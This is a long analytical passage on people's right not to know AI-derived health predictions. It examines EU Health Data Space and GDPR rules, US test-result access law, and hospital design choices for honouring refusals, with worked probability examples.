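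In the best-known case of inference from shopping data, recounted by Wei and colleagues, the American retailer Target sent a customer coupons for maternity products before her family knew she was pregnant. If the customer herself knew, the coupons exposed her secret but did not violate a right not to know. Mühlhoff adds that models like Target's could identify some women as pregnant before they knew themselves. Such a woman might reasonably want to find out from a test she has chosen to take rather than from a coupon. But she will find out soon anyway, and knowing early could affect what she drinks, which medicines she takes and what choices she has about the pregnancy. She therefore has a fairly weak claim not to be told, but a strong claim that the retailer should not reveal the pregnancy to her family.

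Mühlhoff also cites a 2013 study in which researchers predicted people's sexual identity from Facebook data. An adult who knows that he is gay learns nothing about himself from such a prediction. He has good reason to fear what his employer or government might do with it, but that is a matter of confidentiality and use. A 15-year-old who is still working out whom she is attracted to may want to do so for herself. An app that shows her advertisements implying an answer interferes with that, and the answer may be wrong. Privacy gives her a good claim not to be told, even though the information isn't medical.

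It is also doubtful whether a model can make such inferences at all. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) questions the widespread assumption that AI can discover traits like sexual orientation or mental illness from almost any data, including mouse clicks and household electricity use. A company that wrongly believes it can do this may make confident claims to users about themselves with little evidence.

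Inferences about personality are the hardest of these cases to bring under the right. If people had a general right not to hear unflattering descriptions of themselves, a friend would violate it by telling someone he is bad-tempered. Most such descriptions are also opinions that a person can dispute or forget, unlike news of an incurable disease. A chatbot's description of a user as anxious may be rude or mistaken, but it rarely reveals a hidden fact that will change his life.

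But it could do so if it compared how he writes now with how he wrote five years ago. A marked change in personality can be an early sign of dementia, and a user who knew this would learn much the same thing from a remark about his temper as from a risk score.

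## What the law requires when data analysis reveals something about a person

*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) includes rules specifically for researchers who find something in a stranger's medical records. It creates the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing electronic health data between EU member states. Researchers, companies and public bodies will be able to apply for a permit to use patients' data for secondary purposes, including training AI. If they make a significant finding, meaning one that matters to an identifiable person's health, they must report it so that the person can be told, though the person can ask not to be.

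### A lung nodule on an old scan

Suppose Ingrid, who is 62, has a chest scan at a Belgian hospital after a car accident. The radiologist looks for broken ribs and finds none. In 2030, a Finnish team gets a permit to develop an AI model that detects lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but can be early cancers. The team receives thousands of scans with codes in place of names, and the model marks a previously unnoticed nodule on Ingrid's scan.

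Under Article 61(5), the team must report the nodule to the health data access body, the public authority that grants permits. Article 61(3) forbids the team from trying to identify Ingrid. Article 58(3) then requires the access body to inform the data holder, here the hospital. The hospital must inform Ingrid or a health professional who treats her, under conditions set by national law. Article 58(3) also gives people "the right to request not to be informed of such findings". Recital 67, in the Regulation's preamble, repeats this right and adds that countries may delay informing the person until a health professional can explain the findings.

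Disclosure is therefore the default. If Ingrid has never heard of the European Health Data Space, and so has never asked not to be told, the hospital has to tell her about the finding. Berkman favours a similar arrangement for serious, treatable genetic findings. Disclosure by default suits a lung nodule well, because surgeons can often cure lung cancer if it is caught early.

Article 58(3) gives Ingrid a right to make a request but doesn't expressly require the hospital to comply, although the right would be pointless if the hospital could ignore her. It is also unclear whether her refusal stops the hospital from informing her doctor instead. If the hospital can still inform her doctor, the doctor could know about the nodule and have to keep it from her at every appointment.

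None of these provisions applies yet. Article 105 sets 26 March 2027 as the general starting date, but the chapter on secondary use, which contains them all, mostly applies from 26 March 2029. For some kinds of data, including genomic data, the date is 26 March 2031. A researcher who notices the Huntington mutation in a shared genome will come under these rules two years later than one who notices a nodule.

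### What counts as a significant finding

The Regulation does not define a significant finding. *D8.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding as typically significant if it is new, clinically relevant and potentially actionable, such as a lung nodule on a chest scan. The guideline is not legally binding. It was written for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that helps member states prepare for the new system.

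They also treat AI analysis as a source of such findings. A model usually detects only what its developers set it to look for, so a finding can count even if the researchers were searching for it. Ingrid's nodule counts because neither she nor her doctors knew about it. If the team had requested scans only from patients with known nodules, confirming hers would not count. Researchers have no duty to search for anything outside their project, so if her scan had gone to a bone density study, she would probably never hear about the nodule.

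Misek and colleagues warn that preliminary findings on scans can be false alarms. In the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study of heavy smokers, about 96% of suspicious scans did not show cancer. At that rate, if the Finnish model marked 500 unreported nodules, hospitals would have to alarm 500 people to find about 20 cancers. Somebody should check the scans first, but the access body has no medical role, so the guideline leaves this to the hospital and to national rules. Because the hospital may be tempted to play down a nodule that its radiologist missed, the guideline suggests that countries could send such cases to someone independent.

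The guideline also argues that only findings with substantial consequences for a person's health or wellbeing should count as significant. This would spare people "uncertain, non-actionable, or potentially distressing information". On that reading, an 8% risk score would not count, and a Huntington mutation might not either, so people who had never thought to refuse such news would not be told. But each country can set its own criteria, and one could reasonably decide that a near-certain fatal disease is significant even if it is untreatable.

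### How a person would refuse

Misek and colleagues would let member states decide how the refusal works, though they suggest that the data holder should record it. If Ingrid has records at two hospitals, a laboratory and a private clinic, she would have to refuse four times unless her country links their systems. She also has to know about the right. Access bodies must publish information about people's rights, but people have to know where and when to look for it, as Li (2026) points out in an analysis of the Regulation's transparency rules.

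People have a separate right to opt out of secondary use altogether. The guideline leaves countries to decide whether opting out counts as refusing to hear findings. This matters because, as Li explains, an opt-out does not affect a project that already has its permit. If Ingrid opts out in May, she could still get a letter in June about a study that got its permit in April.

According to Misek and colleagues, national law may restrict the right not to be informed if withholding the information could endanger the person or undermine safe care. Silence about an undetected lung cancer could endanger Ingrid, so a country might make the hospital tell her even though she had refused, much as the Oviedo Convention allows. Her refusal would then be best protected for findings that nobody can act on, which may not count as significant anyway.

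The Regulation sets no common rules for how countries recognise each other's refusals. This may not matter while only the Belgian hospital holds Ingrid's scan, because that hospital would contact her under Belgian rules. But if she retires to Spain and takes a copy of the scan to a clinic there, the Spanish clinic may also supply it for research. It would not have to honour, or even know about, a refusal she had registered in Belgium.

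### When nobody can trace the scan

The hospital can find Ingrid only if somebody kept the key that links her code to her name. The hospital can look her up itself if it assigned the code, but if the access body assigned it, that body may have to help. Some countries give the key to an independent organisation, which should use it only on instruction from whoever has the legal power to decide.

If neither the hospital nor the access body can identify Ingrid, the duty to inform her does not apply. Misek and colleagues still want researchers to report findings in data that look anonymous to them, because someone else may hold a key that identifies the people in the data. But if the data are truly anonymous, no one will hear about findings in their own data, although only some people would choose not to know. Ingrid won't hear about the nodule even if she would badly want to.

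The guideline also leaves open whether anyone may identify a person who has asked not to be informed. If the hospital keeps its list of refusals by name, it must find out whose scan it is before it can check the list.

The Regulation protects people from some consequences of staying ignorant. Article 54 forbids anyone who obtains data under a permit to use it to advertise, to make decisions about job offers, or to give people worse terms on insurance or loans. The Finnish team can't sell the finding about Ingrid's nodule to an insurer, even if she never learns of it. Paul, whose keyboard app estimated his risk of Parkinson disease, has no such protection under the Regulation, because the app's maker collected the data itself.

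### Whether an inference is personal data

Paul has to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to most organisations that handle personal data in the EU since 2018. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. The company could argue that his score is only its own guess and therefore not his personal data, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has mostly interpreted the definition broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. In 2014, however, it had held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts in the file were.

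Two more recent rulings favour Paul. eucrim, a European law journal, reports that in *EDPS v SRB* the CJEU held that people's opinions are their personal data. The court also held that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that collected them, even if a recipient can't identify anyone. A Hungarian case, C-169/23, is closer to his situation. According to DataGuidance, the court held that an exception to the GDPR's notice rules covers data "generated by the controller itself", that is, by the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. The exception would make little sense if such data were not personal data.

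The GDPR also bans processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* describes a Lithuanian case about officials who had to declare their partners' names. The EU's Court of Justice held that these names counted as sensitive data because readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from them. In a later case about an online pharmacy, it treated data that indirectly reveal someone's health as health data. Brooks's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data* explains that this applies even if the business never intended to process health data.

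If any data that might reveal an illness were health data, the ban would cover nearly everything a phone records. The court probably did not mean to go that far, since anyone can draw conclusions from a partner's name or an order for medicine, but not from keystroke timing. But once the company runs a model to estimate Paul's risk of Parkinson disease, the estimate is plainly health data.

The company would therefore almost certainly need Paul's explicit consent before calculating the score. This requirement is the best protection the GDPR gives people who would rather not know. The company must tell him what it wants to calculate, and because it asks every user, he learns nothing about himself from the question. But the GDPR doesn't require the company to ask separately whether he wants to hear the result.

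### What a company must disclose, and what people have to request

Article 14 requires organisations to tell people, without waiting for a request, about personal data that was not obtained from them directly. Since the Hungarian case, this includes data the organisation generated itself. The company must tell Paul the purpose and legal basis of the processing, the recipients and the kind of data involved, but it does not have to tell him his score. A notice that the company estimates users' risk of neurological disease reveals nothing about Paul's own risk, as long as every user receives it.

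Organisations can omit individual notices if sending them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, provided they protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Li thinks many users of the European Health Data Space are likely to rely on this exception. Their research could then produce findings about people who never knew anyone was studying their records and had no reason to refuse anything.

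Article 15 entitles Paul to find out whether the company holds data about him and to get a copy. The company can wait for him to ask, which suits someone who would rather not know his score. But if Paul asks for everything because he is curious about what a keyboard app stores, he may get a Parkinson score along with his typing speed. He can ask for a copy without health predictions, but he would have to suspect that the company had made some.

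The law requires more disclosure when somebody has used a score to make a decision. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The customer asked how the credit company had produced her score. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the ruling, explains that the company must describe its procedure well enough for her to understand which of her data it used, and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company wants to keep some of this secret, a regulator or court has to weigh its interests against hers.

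That is a good rule for someone who wants to challenge a credit score. But if an automated system refused Paul insurance because of his Parkinson score, he might learn from the same kind of explanation that faster, steadier typing would have got him the cover, and he would probably guess that his typing showed signs of Parkinson's.

The GDPR does not mention a wish not to know. Article 23 lets national law restrict people's right of access to their data for their own protection, and Recital 67 of the Health Data Space Regulation relies on this to justify delaying bad news. But Article 23 lets legislatures decide what to withhold, rather than leaving that decision to each person as the right not to know does.

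### Objecting to a score, and to automated decisions

Article 21 gives people a right to object to some uses of their data, including profiling. If an organisation relies on the public interest or its own legitimate interests, it must stop when someone objects unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If it relies on consent, as Paul's keyboard company must, he can withdraw his consent instead. The right to object to direct marketing is absolute, so a man who doesn't want to learn about his risk of dementia from a memory clinic's advertisement can make a company stop using his data to target him. These rights work best when people use them before they learn the information, but many people will not think of using them until afterwards.

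Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Paul could therefore have a claim against the keyboard company as well as an insurer that follows the company's score. Neither may base such a decision on health data unless he explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. But if the app only shows him the score, probably no one has made a decision about him.

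Patients have no general right to refuse automated medical decisions, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR* (van Kolfschooten, 2024). The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI, but excludes those involving medical devices. Van Kolfschooten describes diagnostic software that classifies images as positive or negative and shows a doctor only the borderline ones. Article 22 of the GDPR might entitle a patient with a clear positive to have a human check the result, which would make it more reliable but wouldn't let her avoid hearing it.

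These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an earlier draft of their position also dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current GDPR remains in force. None of the changes that White or EDRi describe would add a right not to know.

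### Test results in the United States

American law goes further in favour of patients who want to know. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. The federal rule that implements this ban led hospitals to release test results immediately in 2021. A hospital that delays every biopsy result for three days so that doctors can phone first risks violating the ban.

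A hospital may withhold a result to prevent harm, but if the patient wants to see it, the harm must generally be a danger to someone's life or physical safety, not just the patient's expected distress. European law will be more cautious. The Health Data Space Regulation will give patients immediate online access to their own scans and test results from 26 March 2031, but according to Recital 10, it could be unethical to tell someone online that she has an incurable disease and will probably die of it. Member states will be able to delay such results until a health professional can explain them.

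An American patient can decline to see her results. Under federal guidance, the rule doesn't require hospitals to send information to patients who haven't requested it, and a hospital that keeps a result off the portal at her request is not interfering with access she wants. She can also leave the result unopened or never sign up for the portal. But the rule doesn't require the hospital to offer her a choice, and few patients in the survey by Richwine and colleagues remembered getting one. Her doctor can also still phone her with a result that is kept off the portal.

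Some states have slowed the release of test results. A Texas law passed in 2025 makes providers wait until the third day before they release certain sensitive results online, including those likely to show cancer and those that reveal genetic markers. This gives doctors time to call patients, but the delay also applies to patients who want their results at once.

The federal rule could also cover algorithmic inferences. Patients generally have a right to see records that clinicians use to make decisions about them. If a hospital stores a flag from a model like EchoNext in a patient's record for that purpose, the flag may appear on her portal before a doctor has looked at it.

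### A health alert from a consumer company

None of these laws clearly protects Paul from an alert he didn't want. Suppose he consents to "health insights" by tapping "agree" while setting up the keyboard, and six months later his phone warns him that he may have Parkinson disease. If his consent was valid, the GDPR doesn't forbid the warning. Withdrawing his consent afterwards wouldn't make him forget what he has read. He might have even less protection if the app calculates the score on his phone and the company never receives his data, because the company could argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

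In the United States, the health privacy law that binds hospitals would not normally cover a keyboard company. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company infers from other data, and gives people the right to see and delete it. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that residents can ask for the inferences that businesses hold about them. These rules help people who want to see or control a prediction, but don't require a company to ask people whether they want to hear it.

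Medical device regulators may examine software that claims to detect a disease, checking how often it is right and whether users will understand its warnings. A more accurate alert is better for everyone who gets one, but it may be just as unwelcome to someone who would have chosen not to know. German courts derive the right not to know one's genetic make-up from a general right of personality, so a court might extend it to other predictions. Even then, Paul could sue only after he had seen the alert.

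These laws also don't generally require the company to volunteer what it finds. If it had strong evidence that a user had a treatable cancer, it could usually say nothing, whereas a researcher with a permit would have to report the same finding.

The difference can arise even within one company. The Health Data Space Regulation treats all but the smallest developers of wellness apps as data holders. Suppose outside researchers with a permit find signs of heart disease in data from a sleep app. The developer would have to pass the finding on, and the app's users would have a right to ask not to be informed. If the developer found the same signs with its own model, the Regulation would give users no such right.

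## How an AI system can honour a refusal

Nadia, who is 50, has an ECG before a knee operation. The hospital has a model that could predict future disease from the recording, and she would rather not hear any such prediction. The hospital could leave the model off, hide the result, give it only to her doctor, let her choose which kinds of result she hears, or respect her refusal unless the model finds something urgent and treatable.

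### Leaving the model off

The hospital protects Nadia best by never running the model on her ECG, because then no score exists for anyone to leak, sell or mention by accident. But it still holds the recording and could run the model on it next year, so it should attach her refusal to the recording as well as to the appointment. It should also protect the list of refusals. If people with a family history of a disease refuse more often, an insurer who saw the list could treat a refusal as a warning sign.

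Without the prediction, Nadia loses the chance of an early warning. If the same software also checks her ECG for dangers during surgery, she could lose those checks too, unless the hospital can turn off the prediction separately.

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have argued for a broader right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) explains that the strong version of this right relies on patients' rational concerns about AI, for example that it may take control of key institutions. The paper objects that patients also have rational concerns about many other healthcare practices, so the same argument would let them refuse all of those too. This objection does not apply to Nadia, because she is declining a prediction that her operation does not require, and her refusal does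 not depend on what she thinks of AI.

A single choice to accept or refuse all medical AI would suit few people. In the survey *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, most patients wanted to be able to opt out of AI, but many also favoured its use if it could find diseases that doctors might miss.

### Keeping the result from her

A hospital may have good reasons to run the model even if Nadia never sees the result. Avitabile and colleagues recommend a silent phase for new models that analyse eye images, in which the model runs on real patients without influencing their care, so that researchers can check its predictions and find technical faults. This does Nadia little harm if nobody links the score to her name. If the hospital keeps the score in her record, any future employee or software update could reveal it. Avitabile and colleagues want clear rules on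 whether such scores enter the medical record, whether developers may reuse them for training, and whether patients can see and contest them.

A hidden score also does not help Nadia's health. If her doctor sees it, he can discount an obvious false alarm or watch her more closely. One physician whom Allgårdh and colleagues interviewed wanted AI results to work like laboratory results, arriving in a doctor's inbox and not counting until the doctor had assessed and signed them.

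If only the doctor receives the result, he has to keep a secret from his own patient, as does everyone else who reads the record. The staff treating Martha, the dialysis patient in Lindberg's scenario, have the same problem. Some members of the Parkinson panel interviewed by Luckhaus and colleagues objected to clinician-only results because they wanted to take part in interpreting their own data. That is a good argument against making this arrangement the default, but not against offering it to someone who has asked not to know.

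### Letting her choose by category

Doctors have begun to consider which predictions they would disclose. Allgårdh and colleagues interviewed 12 physicians in the Stockholm region between February and April 2024, for about half an hour each. Four worked in cardiology, three in surgery, two in family medicine, and one each in internal medicine, paediatrics and emergency medicine. All read ECGs daily or almost daily, but none had used this kind of AI in practice.

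In interviews about a prediction tool, one physician compared its predictions to BRCA results and thought it unethical not to inform a patient if doctors could prevent or delay the disease. Another imagined a 22-year-old's ECG revealing an increased risk of Huntington disease, and asked, "How should they live their life?" Others worried about distressing patients with uncertain results, or wanted clear rules on disclosure. The tool was hypothetical, eight physicians joined through referrals from the first four, and some questions may have been leading. The interviews therefore show which problems doctors anticipate, but not how many doctors hold each view.

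Allgårdh and colleagues conclude that hospitals need rules on which findings to disclose, who should disclose them and what follow-up to offer. They think these rules should also address whether patients can decline certain categories of prognostic information. Avitabile and colleagues make a similar proposal for eye images. They would have consent forms distinguish immediate care from storage and research, and both from the production of extra risk estimates. They also think clinics should consider letting patients decline uncertain inferences that fall outside the original purpose of care and have no proven benefit.

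Treatability is probably the most useful way to categorise findings. Some patient representatives interviewed for *Ethical challenges in biomarker research and precision medicine* said patients would want to know about an unexpected finding only if a cure existed. Certainty matters too, since someone might want to hear about a confirmed heart defect but not an 8% risk of one.

Nadia could manage a form with four or five such categories, but not one that listed each of the more than 1,000 diseases Delphi-2M predicts. Any short form will be crude, though. When Monteiro and colleagues asked ChatGPT users about inferences from their conversations, users were generally least willing to share those about relationships and most willing to share those about interests. But answers varied so much within each category that the researchers advised against blanket bans.

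Nadia can receive the warnings she wants without the others by choosing categories of prediction. The software may still calculate the predictions she declined, and the hospital then holds them unless it deletes them at once.

### Overriding the refusal

The hospital could promise to respect refusals except when it finds something urgent and treatable. This could save Nadia's life, but a flag alone does not establish that a patient has such a condition. If the hospital overrode refusals because of a flag alone, then in the example of 10,000 people it would disturb twelve people for each one who was going to fall ill.

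The hospital should therefore look for confirmation first, perhaps in Nadia's older ECGs or scans. Avitabile and colleagues likewise distinguish confirmed findings of clear significance from signals that need a repeat test or a specialist's opinion, and from signals that nobody should disclose. Often the hospital can't confirm a flag without contacting her. It then has to judge whether the danger is grave and likely enough to justify the call.

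Before it runs the model, the hospital should also explain when it might tell Nadia a result despite her refusal, so that she can ask it not to run the model at all. As with genetic findings, a tick in a general box gives the hospital little reason to stay silent about an urgent, treatable disease, but a refusal she made after discussing that possibility should stand unless her condition endangers others. For example, if Nadia drives a bus and could lose consciousness at the wheel, her passengers' safety may justify telling her.

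### What an offer or a silence reveals

Nadia starts with a 1% risk. Suppose the hospital runs the model on all 10,000 people and then writes only to those the model flagged, asking whether they would like their results. If Nadia knows how the hospital chose whom to write to, she can infer from a letter that her risk is 8.3%, or from the lack of one that it is 0.11%. Either way, she learns something about her risk without agreeing to, and if she gets a letter, declining the result doesn't undo that.

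The general rule is

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more often the event happens to people who will develop the disease than to people who will not. Nadia's odds start at 1 to 99. The letter goes to 90% of those who will fall ill and 10% of those who won't, a ratio of 9, so it changes her odds to 1 to 11, or 8.3%. Silence has a ratio of one ninth, which makes her odds 1 to 891, or 0.11%.

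A hospital can protect people who decline by asking everyone before it runs the model. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 patients decline and the hospital leaves them out. They hear nothing whether their risk is high or low, so they learn nothing about it from silence (the likelihood ratio is 1). The 7,000 who accepted can take silence as good news, but they agreed to that. An override for urgent findings weakens this protection slightly, because people who declined can then infer from silence that the hospital has probably found nothing urgent.

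Smartwatches show the same effect. AAFP reports a likelihood ratio of 5.35 for the Apple Watch's high blood pressure alert and 0.64 for the absence of an alert. According to the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026), an alert raises the probability of high blood pressure from 14% to 47% in adults under 30, and no alert lowers it to 10%. In people aged 60 and over, an alert raises it from 45% to 81%, but without one it is still 34%.

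People can mistake the absence of a warning for a sign that they are well. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that Cohen, who led the analysis, has met several patients who answered a diagnosis of high blood pressure with "Well, my watch didn't alert me!" A system that honours refusals should therefore remind people who have turned off its warnings that they could still be ill.

### Referrals and advertisements

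Even a well-designed question cannot protect Nadia if the hospital later acts on a hidden result. Suppose her doctor sees her score, and over the next year the hospital sends 80% of the 1,080 flagged people for a heart scan, along with 2% of everyone else for ordinary reasons. It then refers 864 flagged people and 178 others, and about 72 of these 1,042 people will develop the disease. If Nadia knows how the hospital uses the model and gets a referral she can't otherwise explain, she can estimate her risk at 6.9%, nearly as high as if she had opened the result.

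The hospital could disguise its referrals by scanning more of the people who weren't flagged. If it scanned 20% of them instead of 2%, it would carry out about 1,600 extra scans, and a referral would still raise Nadia's estimated risk to 2.8%. It would do better to use appointments that everyone has anyway. An eye clinic, for example, could check a doubtful result by repeating the photograph at each patient's next routine visit.

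Fertility clinics have faced a similar problem. *Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis of Neurodegenerative Diseases* discusses couples who want a clinic to transfer only embryos without a mutation, but do not want to learn whether the parent at risk carries it. If the clinic has no embryo to transfer, the couple may guess that the parent is a carrier. If the parent does not carry the mutation, the clinic still has to perform the procedure so that the couple learn nothing. Exclusion testing avoids this pretence because the clinic never finds out either, and leaving Nadia's model off has the same advantage.

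Companies can reveal a hidden prediction in the same way. If a company shows advertisements for a heart clinic mainly to people with high scores, hiding Nadia's score from her achieves little. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a person who tells a chatbot about their terminal cancer and later applies for life insurance. If the insurer's AI system has access to the chatbot's model or memory, it may recommend refusing cover, even though nobody at the insurer has read the conversation. This applicant already knew about the cancer, but if the chatbot had inferred a disease from a user's questions, the insurer's refusal might be the user's first hint of it. A company that hides a score at someone's request should therefore also keep the score from influencing anything that person is likely to notice.

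### Health assistants that adapt what they disclose

Some health assistants combine a chatbot with data from a watch or other sensors. Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, propose that such assistants adapt what they disclose to the user's situation. They distinguish answers a user requested from unprompted alerts, which may come at a busy or vulnerable moment. An alert that makes someone anxious can raise their heart rate, which the assistant may then interpret as further evidence of stress.

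Designers can vary how much data the assistant shows, when it speaks, whether it asks or instructs, how confident it sounds, and how easily the user can correct it. Lee and Calvo suggest that it show less detail, sound less certain and ask more questions if it detects signs of anxiety. It might mention "heightened arousal" and ask whether the user has just exercised, instead of announcing that they are stressed. They also suggest that it normally wait for questions or give occasional summaries, and use continuous alerts only for higher risks.

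Waiting for a question is the most useful of these ideas for someone who would rather not know, but it does not settle what the question covers. When the woman from the Huntington family asks a chatbot why she keeps dropping things, she has not asked whether her disease has begun. The chatbot could first ask whether she wants general explanations or an assessment based on everything it knows about her, provided it asks the same of everyone who raises a health problem.

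Softer wording can also give bad news away once a user notices that her assistant becomes vague and gentle before delivering it. Lee and Calvo propose a design but do not test it on users, so nobody knows whether it would reduce anxiety. The design also requires the assistant to infer the user's emotional state, which she may not want either.

### Predicting who wants to know

If nobody asked Nadia in time, a hospital might try to predict her answer. A similar idea came up in the Parkinson panel.

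Researchers have developed the idea mostly for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the formal proposal in 2014. They proposed surveying many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, and using the answers to estimate what a similar patient would choose. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* describes such predictors, built from data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used only demographic data, another used what a hospital record would probably contain, and a third added more detail about personal preferences.

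The main objection is that a patient's treatment should reflect her own values rather than what people of her age, sex or income usually want. As *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains, Earp and colleagues tried to meet this objection by proposing a language model trained on the individual's own digital footprint, such as social media posts. That may capture more of the person, but it needs far more private data.

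Whether someone wants information may be partly predictable. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, a Dutch survey of 524 people with advanced cancer, found that between 25% and 31% preferred not to know how long they were likely to live, and that this preference was associated with sex and stage of treatment. But suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients would rather not know, and a model classifies 80% of each group correctly. A clinic that followed the model would withhold the prognosis from 380 people, 140 of whom wanted it, and would give it to 60 people who did not want it.

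A prediction that Nadia can't cope with bad news is sensitive information. An advertiser could exploit it, and she might be upset to learn that the hospital considers her fragile. She may also not want anyone to make this prediction, and the hospital can't solve that problem by predicting whether she would object. If it can ask her beforehand, it doesn't need to predict. A prediction is easiest to defend when asking would reveal the result and the disease is untreatable. If the disease is treatable, withholding the result because of a wrong prediction could kill her.

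### How long a refusal should last

Nadia's refusal should cover all predictions on a subject, such as heart disease, rather than one version of a model. Avitabile and colleagues point out that retraining or a software update can change the score of a patient whose health has not changed. If her refusal covered only one version, she would have to renew it after every update.

A large improvement in accuracy is a reason to ask again. Nadia may have refused because 11 in 12 flags were false alarms, and she might want the result from a model whose flags were right nine times in ten. A new treatment is a stronger reason, because a refusal made when the disease was incurable may not apply once it can be cured.

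The hospital can safely ask Nadia again if it is responding to a public event, such as a new treatment. It can write to everyone who refused predictions of that disease, whether or not it holds a score for them, so the letter reveals nothing about Nadia herself. If she doesn't reply, the hospital should treat her like someone it has never asked about a treatable disease, unless her original refusal covered the possibility of a treatment. She could also ask from the start to hear nothing "until there is a treatment".

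Asking people after every small advance could pressure them into giving in, as with Martha. For people who have just learned they are at risk of Huntington disease, the European Society of Human Genetics recommends in *Cascade counselling and testing* that discussions about testing be ongoing and led by the patient. A hospital could similarly let Nadia change her choices whenever she likes and contact her only when a treatment or a much better model appears.

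Hospitals and companies can also let predictions expire. Some of the ChatGPT users Monteiro and colleagues studied wanted inferences that were useful only in one conversation to disappear afterwards, and the researchers recommend building in such "decay". If the hospital deleted unused scores after a few months, it would hold fewer predictions that it had to keep from people who had refused them. It would lose little, because if Nadia changed her mind, it could run the current model on her old ECG or, better, on a new one.
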